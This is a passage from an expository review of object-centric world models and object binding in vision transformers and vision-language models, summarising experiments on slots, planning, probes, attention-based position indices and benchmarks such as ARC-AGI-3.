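Masking helped only when the slots were poor and the model had proprioception. The study suggests that the predictor was then relying on the pusher's measured state instead of learning how the visible objects affect each other. With good slots, neither masking nor proprioception was necessary.

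This seriously challenges Causal-JEPA's explanation of its success on PushT, but not its results on CLEVRER, where masking helped even though there is no robot and therefore no proprioception. The number of moving objects may explain the difference. PushT has only two, so hiding one leaves little information for inferring its path, whereas a CLEVRER video can contain several objects that collide.

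The link between mask quality and planning success was also weaker in OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a small cube in 3D. Mask scores started high, and planning success soon stopped improving. The arm fills much more of the picture than the cube, so a mask score is a poor measure of how well the model picks out the cube, which is the object that matters. The test is also easy to pass by luck, since random actions succeed 48% of the time, compared with 2% on PushT.

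### New colours and new shapes

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* also changed the PushT scenes after training. It compared the SlotContrast model with DINO-WM and with LeWorldModel, which represents the whole scene as one vector and learns its encoder from scratch. When the objects had new colours, the SlotContrast model kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately, and LeWorldModel failed badly. A new background colour was hard for all three.

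The first two models both use pretrained DINO features, which probably explain most of their robustness. The two were about equally robust in OGBench-Cube. The experiment shows that a model with slots can tolerate a change of appearance, but it is only weak evidence that the slots are the reason.

All the models failed when the pusher or the block had a new shape. A red T moves in the same way as a grey T, but an L turns differently when pushed at the same point. Representing the block and the pusher in separate, accurate slots isn't enough to predict how an L will move, because the world model has learned how one particular shape responds to contact with another.

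### Learning slots and movement together

In the systems above, the encoder finishes training before the world model starts. *GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) trains both together from recorded images and actions, without using pretrained features or reconstructing the images. As with V-JEPA, training has to rule out the trivial solution of giving every image the same code.

GOLeWM prevents this by combining the slots into one vector for the whole scene and training these scene vectors to follow a bell-shaped distribution, which they can't do if they are all the same. One predictor learns how the scene vector changes, and another learns how each slot changes. Another term in the training error encourages each slot to cover similar content in every video, so the planner can compare slots directly with those of the goal.

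Two of the four test tasks involve no pushing. In Two-Room, an agent moves through a doorway, and in Reacher, an arm has to match a target pose. The table gives success rates in percent.

| World model | Two-Room | Reacher | PushT | OGBench-Cube | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.3 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 67.3 | 79.8 |
| DINO-WM without proprioception | 100.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 | 84.8 |
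| GOLeWM, planning with the scene vector | 89.8 | 83.0 | 88.1 | 71.3 | 83.1 |
| GOLeWM, planning with slots | 99.8 | 83.6 | 96.1 | 92.0 | 92.9 |
| Similar slots trained by redrawing pictures | 99.8 | 84.7 | 81.0 | 63.9 | 82.3 |

The scores for LeWorldModel and DINO-WM come from an earlier publication. The comparison within GOLeWM is a better test of slots. With the same encoder, planning with slots scored 9.8 points higher than planning with the scene vector. The test is imperfect because the two predictors have different designs.

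The advantage may come partly from the distance the planner minimizes. In one PushT model, the slots for the pusher and the block accounted for 95.9% of the variation among the slots, and the background slot for less than 0.01%, so the distance between slots mostly reflects whether the pusher and block are in the right place. In the scene vector, the variation was spread over many more directions. This difference would also explain why slots helped by 10 points in Two-Room, where only one object moves and there are no interactions to predict.

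GOLeWM's results also suggest that the link between masks and planning is not simple. Without the term that gives each slot consistent content, the masks in an example picture overlapped more, but the success rate on PushT was still 97.0%, compared with 98.3% for the full version. Donninelli and Panizon trained each of these versions only once.

Its slots are also not fully separate. A linear probe could estimate the block's position from the slot that covers the pusher, with a correlation of 0.87, perhaps partly because the pusher is usually near the block. But a small nonlinear probe could also estimate both objects' positions from the background slot, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. A slot can therefore contain information about objects outside its mask.

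*Slot-JEPA* (2026) learns slots from the features of V-JEPA 2.1, freezes them, and then adapts the predictor to each task. *Latent Particle World Models* (2026) learns object codes and their movement jointly, but does so by reconstructing the video.

### Good predictions, poor control

In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025), Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues expected that separate codes for an object's position, size and appearance would help a robot handle new combinations of shape and colour. Their model, DLPWM, represents each object as a particle with these properties. It trains a policy, a network that chooses actions, on sequences that the world model generates, rather than searching for a plan at each step. They compared DLPWM with DreamerV3, which trains a policy in the same way but has no separate object codes.

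DLPWM reconstructed images more accurately than DreamerV3. On two combinations of shape and colour that were missing from its training, its perceptual error was 0.064, compared with 0.096 for DreamerV3. The two models' errors in predicting the next 15 steps were about equal. But on a cube-lifting task, DLPWM's policy earned less reward than DreamerV3's. It learned to reach the cube but had trouble grasping and lifting it.

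To find out why, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 contacts between the arm and an object. The object's code began to change up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was close but had not yet moved anything. A policy that receives this code gets a false signal that the object has changed, at the point when precision matters most.

The explanation is plausible, but they did not correct the shift and check whether control improved. They suggest that giving the policy a running average of each code might help. The experiments used only two training runs per model, so the size of the disadvantage is uncertain. Still, the result shows that accurate pictures of the future are not enough for control.

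### More objects than in training

The counting argument implies that an agent with object codes should be able to cope with additional objects. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, tested this with a simulated arm that pushes coloured cubes to the places in a goal picture. The agent has no world model and learns the value of its actions by trial and error. A transformer receives a set of particles, so the number of objects can vary. After training with three cubes, the agent had these results, in percent:

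| Cubes in the test | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with every cube in place | 83.8 | 72.3 | 57.0 | 39.8 |
| Cubes in place | 94.2 | 91.2 | 87.6 | 82.6 |

The success rate in the first row falls quickly partly because one misplaced cube makes the whole attempt fail. If the agent still had a 94.2% chance of placing each cube correctly, and the placements were independent, it would get all six right 0.942⁶ ≈ 70% of the time. So about a third of the drop from 83.8% to 39.8% would occur even if the agent handled each cube as well as it did with fewer cubes.

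The agent could also sort twelve cubes by colour around three goal positions. Haramati and colleagues prove that, for tasks with a suitable structure, the error grows at most in proportion to the number of extra objects. In practice, agents trained with only one or two cubes did much worse when one more was added. The researchers suggest that an agent needs at least three cubes in training to encounter enough situations in which cubes get in each other's way.

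Such an agent can fail if its object representations are poor. Haramati and colleagues tried replacing particles with Slot Attention, which often put two cubes into one slot. The agent then learned to push both cubes to the midpoint between their goals, and almost never succeeded.

Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026) later added intermediate goals in *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, training a network to propose scenes on the way to the final goal. The agent discards proposals it is unlikely to reach, pursues the remaining one closest to the goal, and repeats the process. Because the network represents objects separately, it tends to propose scenes in which only a few objects have moved. The method more than doubled the success rate on the hardest task, and the agent could also handle more objects than it was trained on.

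### Tree search with object models

The cross-entropy method evaluates whole sequences of actions. Monte Carlo tree search instead builds a tree of possible actions and their predicted results, and mostly explores the promising branches. Vakhitov and colleagues combined this search with slots in ObjectZero, which predicts each slot's future state from its current state and the influence of every other slot. ObjectZero did about as well as EfficientZeroV2, a similar agent without slots, on a reaching task and a lifting task.

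Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) present their next system, COMET, in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*. It adds a weight for each object's relevance to the decision, a mechanism from Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. If two objects would otherwise receive equal attention but have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first has nine times as much influence on the choice of action.

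COMET had a higher average score across eight tasks than the other agents early in training. It did best on two tasks that require comparing objects, with one target among several distractors. Its results were only moderate on lifting and pushing a cube, probably because the encoder sometimes merged the cube with the background. Another object-centred agent, OCDreamer, performed better with these imperfect slots.

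### Tracking or relational reasoning?

Success at planning is evidence of relational reasoning only if the task requires it. Haramati and colleagues (2024) tested this directly by comparing their agent with SMORL, which moves one object at a time and ignores the others. Both agents were given the cubes' true positions. With three cubes and goals anywhere on the table, SMORL succeeded 93.2% of the time and their agent 97.8%. When the goals were side by side, so that placing one cube could dislodge another, SMORL fell to 71.6% while their agent reached 96.3%. The first task therefore mostly requires good tracking, and the second also requires the agent to consider how the cubes affect each other.

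The tasks in this section can be sorted in the same way:

| What the agent must do | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Track one moving thing | Two-Room, Reacher |
| Track several objects and move each separately | Cubes with goals spread over the table |
| Predict the effect of contact | PushT, OGBench-Cube, lifting a cube |
| Allow for obstruction or order | Cubes with adjacent goals, cubes in a narrow corridor |
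| Compare the properties of objects | COMET's two comparison tasks |

PushT involves a relation, since the block moves only if the pusher touches it, but every attempt uses the same two shapes. The failures with new shapes suggest that an agent can learn how this pair behaves without learning a general rule about X pushing Y. *AnyGoal* (2026) found a similar limit when the shapes stayed the same and the goal changed. A world model trained on PushT did poorly on Avoid-T, which requires only ordinary movement around the surface. Each position and action was familiar from training, but the demonstrations had rarely combined them as Avoid-T requires.

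## Objects in transformers that have no slots

Most of the planning agents described so far get their objects from a module that a designer added for that purpose. The large vision models in wide use today are transformers that work directly on image patches and have no such module. Experiments published since 2025 have found that these networks still learn a good deal about which patches belong to the same object. Some models that combine vision with language also use an object's position to look up its features.

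### Do two patches belong together?

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe on the vectors *x* and *y* of two patches from the same photograph. It estimates the probability that the patches belong to one object:

*p* = *σ*(*x*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₂*y* + *b*)

The learned matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ shorten the two patch vectors, *b* is a constant, and *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe is called quadratic because it multiplies numbers from one patch by numbers from the other.

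To see why multiplication helps, suppose one number in each patch vector is 1 for patches of a cube and −1 for patches of a ball.

| Patches | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Cube and cube | 1 | 2 |
| Ball and ball | 1 | −2 |
| Cube and ball | −1 | 0 |

If the probe doubles the product and *b* is 0, it gives a probability of 0.88 for the first two pairs and 0.12 for the third. A linear probe can only use the sum, and no single threshold separates 0 from both 2 and −2. In the experiment, the quadratic probe did much better than a linear one.

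The table gives the best accuracy for four networks of the same size. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

| Network | What it learned from | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Images without labels | 90.2 |
| Supervised network | Images with category labels | 84.2 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 82.9 |
| MAE | Filling in missing pixels | 76.3 |

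With DINOv2-Large, the probe avoided about 64% of the errors that come from always giving the same answer, and with MAE about 14%. Li and colleagues conclude that binding comes from certain kinds of training, not automatically from the transformer design.

The probe did more than recognise categories, since a version that first assigned each patch to a category and then compared the categories was less accurate. In a test picture with two identical red cars, the quadratic probe distinguished the cars in DINOv2's middle layers but classified them as one object in the last layers. The network must use position to separate such cars, because attention would give identical patches identical outputs without position information. A probe for position also became less accurate in the late layers.

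### Scrambling the signal

To test whether DINOv2 uses this information, Li and colleagues took the part of each patch vector that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the picture's patches. They then retrained a simple segmentation layer on the altered vectors. In another version, they replaced that part with its average across the patch's object, using the true outlines. The table gives segmentation scores (mean IoU, in percent) and the error on the main part of DINOv2's original training task.

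| Binding part of the vectors | Segmentation by category | Segmentation by object | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| Half shuffled | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| All shuffled | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.6 | 37.0 | – |

Shuffling hurt segmentation by object the most, as expected if this part of the vector encodes which object a patch belongs to. The training error also rose, which suggests that the information helps with the task DINOv2 was trained on. But Li and colleagues assume, as they acknowledge, that the probe cleanly separates binding from other features. If it doesn't, shuffling also destroys information about colour or texture, and that alone could lower the scores. The researchers tested only segmentation, not reasoning, and say that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other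 tasks.

### Nearby patches and continuous edges

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe could do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answer depends on the distance *d* between two patches of one object, and found that this formula fits well:

*P*(same | *d*) = *a* e^(−*d*/*λ*) + *c*

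For DINOv3 on everyday photographs, *λ* was about 5.5 patches and *c* about 0.43, so the part of the probability above 0.43 shrinks to 37% of its size with every 5.5 patches of distance. The average probability was 0.69 for the closest pairs and 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. On another set of photographs, the probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% in objects of 64 patches or more.

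The probe was also about 13 percentage points worse at rejecting a pair when the two objects belonged to the same category. With a simple measure of similarity between patch vectors, the gap was less than half as large. Singal concludes that the signal has a local part, which fades with distance, and a weaker part that follows the category more than the individual object. A slot with an accurate mask would link the two ends of a bus as well as it links neighbouring patches, so the probe finds a much looser kind of object than such a slot would represent.

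In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) asked whether the signal depends on continuous contours. They trained probes on pictures of two identical blobs placed close together, then tested them on intact and scrambled pictures. They scrambled the pictures either by rotating every patch that contained part of a blob or by shuffling each blob's patches among the places it covered. Guessing would score about 50%.

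| Network | Intact blobs (%) | Scrambled blobs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 98.7 | 87.2 |
| MAE | 99.0 | 87.3 |
| Supervised network | 95.5 | 84.7 |
| CLIP | 91.3 | 81.3 |

Across seven networks, continuity added 6 to 12 points to the probes' accuracy, but the probes still did well without it. Part of the drop may come from testing the probes on a kind of picture they had not been trained on. Tartaglini and Lepori then found parts of the networks, mostly in the first four layers, that respond when a line continues from one patch into the next. Disabling the five most sensitive parts often reduced accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones.

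These networks can use a continuous edge in a still picture, whereas Kellman and Spelke's four-month-olds needed to see the rod move.

### Where patches get their information

It is hard to explain why MAE scores 99.0% on the blobs but 76.3% on photographs. A study of attention heads suggests one explanation. A head is a unit in a transformer layer that moves information between patches. It computes a query, a key and a value from each patch vector, and these correspond to *q*, *k* and *v* in Slot Attention. The better one patch's query matches another patch's key, the more of the other patch's value the first patch receives.

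*Objects as Addresses* (2026) tested whether attention heads distinguish two objects of the same category, such as two zebras. It compared pairs of patches from one zebra with pairs from two zebras, matching them for the distance and direction between patches so that neither could explain the result. The score is the probability that a pair from one animal ranks above a pair from two, so 0.5 is chance. The study used no probe, but it did use labelled pictures to select the most informative heads.

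| Network | Similarity of patch vectors | Attention in the selected head |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| CLIP | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| MAE | 0.62 | 0.81 |

MAE had the highest attention score of the eight networks in the study, and even its patch vectors did better than DINOv2's. DINOv2's advantage in the first experiment may therefore come partly from its clear representation of categories, which helps when most pairs of different objects also differ in category, like a chair and a wall. A low probe score doesn't show that a network lacks the information.

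The study also found that patches of one object tend to draw information from the same region of the picture. It calls the average position of that region the patch's address:

*μ*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the weight that patch *i* gives to patch *j*, and *p*ⱼ is the position of patch *j*. A patch that gives a weight of 0.8 to a patch in column 3 and 0.2 to one in column 8 has an address in column 4. A person's head and torso look different but had similar addresses. Identical copies of a zebra had different addresses, and when a copy moved, its address moved with it.

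In 215 photographs of groups of people, the study edited one attention head's query for a patch on person A so that it matched the same region as the query for a patch on person B. The head's attention shifted towards B, while random edits of the same size had little effect. But later heads still attended more to person A, so the edit redirected one head without changing which person the network as a whole assigned the patch to.

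Grouping DINOv2's patches by the part of the query that selects a region gave an FG-ARI of 0.62 on photographs with repeated objects, compared with 0.36 for SPOT, a model with slots. However, *Objects as Addresses* reports that this grouping leaves imperfect outlines and breaks up the background, which FG-ARI ignores. The result shows that DINOv2 separates similar objects better than one would expect from its final patch vectors, but the method doesn't yet produce the complete objects that slot models are meant to produce.

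Grouping patches that belong to the same object is also different from matching each colour to its shape. Huang and colleagues measured this matching in DINOv2-Large with pictures of 18 coloured shapes. Describing the objects present took 39.9 bits on average. A probe recovered 36.8 bits (92.2%) from the full set of patch vectors, but only 19.4 bits (48.5%) from the single vector that summarises the picture. A system that receives only the summary could therefore match colours to the wrong shapes, even though the patches contain nearly all the information. Huang and colleagues warn that their probes measure what can be decoded, not what the network uses.

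### Looking up an object by its position

A vision language model passes the patch vectors to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied one such model, Qwen2-VL-7B. They gave it a picture of several coloured shapes and had it complete a caption that described all but one of the shapes.

It appears to do this in two steps. One set of heads, mainly in layers 18 to 21, computes the position of the missing object. Another set, mainly in layers 21 to 27, uses that position to look up the object's colour and shape in the patches. Assouel and colleagues found the heads by copying the outputs of individual heads for one picture into the processing of another and measuring how the answer changed.

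They tested the second step with a swap. The model had to name the colour of a given shape in a picture of four objects. For each pair of positions A and B, the researchers calculated the average difference between the keys of the patches there:

*D* = average of (*key at B* − *key at A*)

Averaging over many pictures removes most of the effect of particular colours and shapes, leaving mainly the difference in position. They then added *D* to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from those of the object at B.

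Suppose a red square on the left has the key (1, 0), a blue circle on the right has (0, 1), and the query for "left" is (4, 0). Ignoring the usual scaling, the scores are 4 and 0, so the head takes 98% of its information from the square and the model answers red. *D* is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). After the swap, the square has the key (0, 1) and the circle has (1, 0). With the same query, the head now takes 98% of its information from the circle, and the model answers that the square is blue.

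In the real model, the swap changed the answer as predicted in 93% to 99% of cases when applied to layers 21 to 28. It was much less effective in earlier layers or in all layers at once. The swap gives stronger evidence than a probe can, because it shows that changing the index changes the model's answer in a predictable way.

*Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, extends the tests to seven open models with up to 32 billion weights. It also divides the first step between heads that find the positions of objects already mentioned and heads that select the position of the next object. In realistic pictures of two coloured animals, editing the indices worked more than 79% of the time for every model and type of head. The researchers tried several edit strengths and numbers of heads, and these results are from the best settings.

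### When objects share features

Models make more binding errors when the objects in a picture share colours and shapes. Assouel and colleagues compared grids in which the objects had mostly different features with grids in which every colour and shape appeared several times, and found that the position index was weaker in the second kind. They then replaced the layer-18 vector at the last word with an average from the easier grids for the same target position. The table gives the model's accuracy in completing the caption.

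| Grid | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, index replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 objects | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 16 objects | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which supports the idea that weak indices cause some of the errors. But the researchers had to know the correct position to choose the right average, so they in effect gave the model the missing object's location. Many errors remained, which suggests that other steps also fail when objects share features. The experiment also doesn't explain why the indices become weaker.

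Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, traced where the positions come from in five models. They trained probes to read an object's place in a row from its patches, then applied them to the empty background. Their outputs were consistent there too, in strips lined up with the nearest object. Further experiments showed that the language model forms its own indices on the patches of objects, but these play only a secondary role. Most of the position information comes from the vision encoder, which spreads it across the whole picture. Strengthening this information in all patches corrected up to 55% of the models' wrong answers about spatial relations in everyday photographs.

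### Is the index a symbol?

The best argument that the index is a symbol is that it works whatever object it refers to. "Fetch the colour of the object at X" is a rule with a variable, and the swap shows that X can refer to the red square or the blue circle while the rule stays the same. Assouel and colleagues also took indices from the caption task and inserted them while the models answered another kind of question, such as which colour is directly above the star. Accuracy rose in the five models that had room to improve, so an index seems to mean the same thing in both tasks. In the Qwen models, the index depends mostly on an object's position relative to the other objects rather than its position in the picture.

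Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found something similar in text-only models. Some attention heads turn words into abstract variables, and others work with the variables and turn the result back into words. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* reports a three-stage mechanism in a vision transformer that also receives the question. One stage binds features, and another locates the object the question refers to.

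However, the index may be little more than a coordinate. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives an informal proof that such indices arise in any vision language model that encodes the positions of patches, as these models must. Background patches carry the same information, which fits this view because they contain no object to refer to. The indices also weaken when objects look alike, whereas a true symbol should be unaffected by what it stands for.

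Assouel and colleagues reply that encoding positions doesn't by itself group the patches of one object under one index, or produce heads that select an index and use it to retrieve features. They leave open how far the transformer's design, in particular its separation of keys from values, encourages such grouping and retrieval.

The index resembles a role in Smolensky's tensor product, with a position as the role and the object's features as its filler. That is enough for variable binding within one still picture, but an object file also stays with an object as it moves. Fodor's co-author Zenon Pylyshyn also proposed that human vision uses indices that don't depend on an object's features, but in his theory an index stays with a moving object. The experiments on vision language models used still pictures, so they don't show whether an index would follow the ball behind the cube. They also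 don't show a model chaining several relations, as in the balance scale example.

### Current models on binding and core knowledge

Most of the evidence about binding errors comes from open models such as Qwen2-VL, because researchers can edit the activity inside them. These models are smaller and older than the best systems of late 2026. Reports from 2024 that vision language models have trouble counting a few objects, or finding one among many, are also too old to describe current models.

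Models from 2026 still do poorly on some tests of core knowledge, as Gemini 4 Argon did when it had to follow a hidden ball by sound. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) tested video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2, on 100 kinds of task, some based on object permanence, solidity and number. The generator receives a first frame and an instruction and must produce a video of the solution, which a program checks by fixed rules. The strongest model fell far short of people. Training an open generator on up to a million examples improved its results even on unfamiliar tasks, but the gains levelled off well below human performance.

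Progress has been much faster on ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in a paper of the same name in March 2026. It consists of small games on grids of coloured cells. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover the goal and the rules by acting. The games use no language or factual knowledge, only core knowledge.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) lists the assumptions about objects behind the first ARC test, which he created. Cells that touch or share a colour can form one object, objects persist when something hides them, and objects affect each other through contact. These assumptions are close to Spelke's principles of cohesion, continuity and contact. The puzzles are built on them but don't include a list of objects, so the agent has to work out which cells belong together.

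| Tested | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch | March 2026 | under 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, standard setup | November 2026 | 70.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup | November 2026 | 79 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, setup adapted to OpenAI's models | November 2026 | 100 |

People could solve all the games at launch. Zvi Mowshowitz reports the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026), quoting ARC Prize for GPT-6.2 Astra's. The two results for GPT-6.2 Astra differ by almost 30 points, which shows that the software around a model matters a great deal.

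If GPT-6.2 Astra is a transformer without slots, like the earlier models whose designs are public, its score is strong evidence that a system can solve new problems about objects without an explicit object module. The score is weaker evidence that a system can find objects without one, because a block of coloured cells is much easier to separate from its surroundings than a chair in a photograph. Slots might still help a learner with little data, since these models were trained on far more data than any infant receives.

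The score also does not show how the model represents the objects. It might use position indices like those in Qwen2-VL, or patterns that no probe has yet been designed to find. Whatever its internal vectors are like, it might also keep track of objects in the text it writes while reasoning, with sentences such as "the blue block is now in row 3". If OpenAI can find position indices in the model, it could swap those of two blocks during a game and check whether the model then moves the wrong block.
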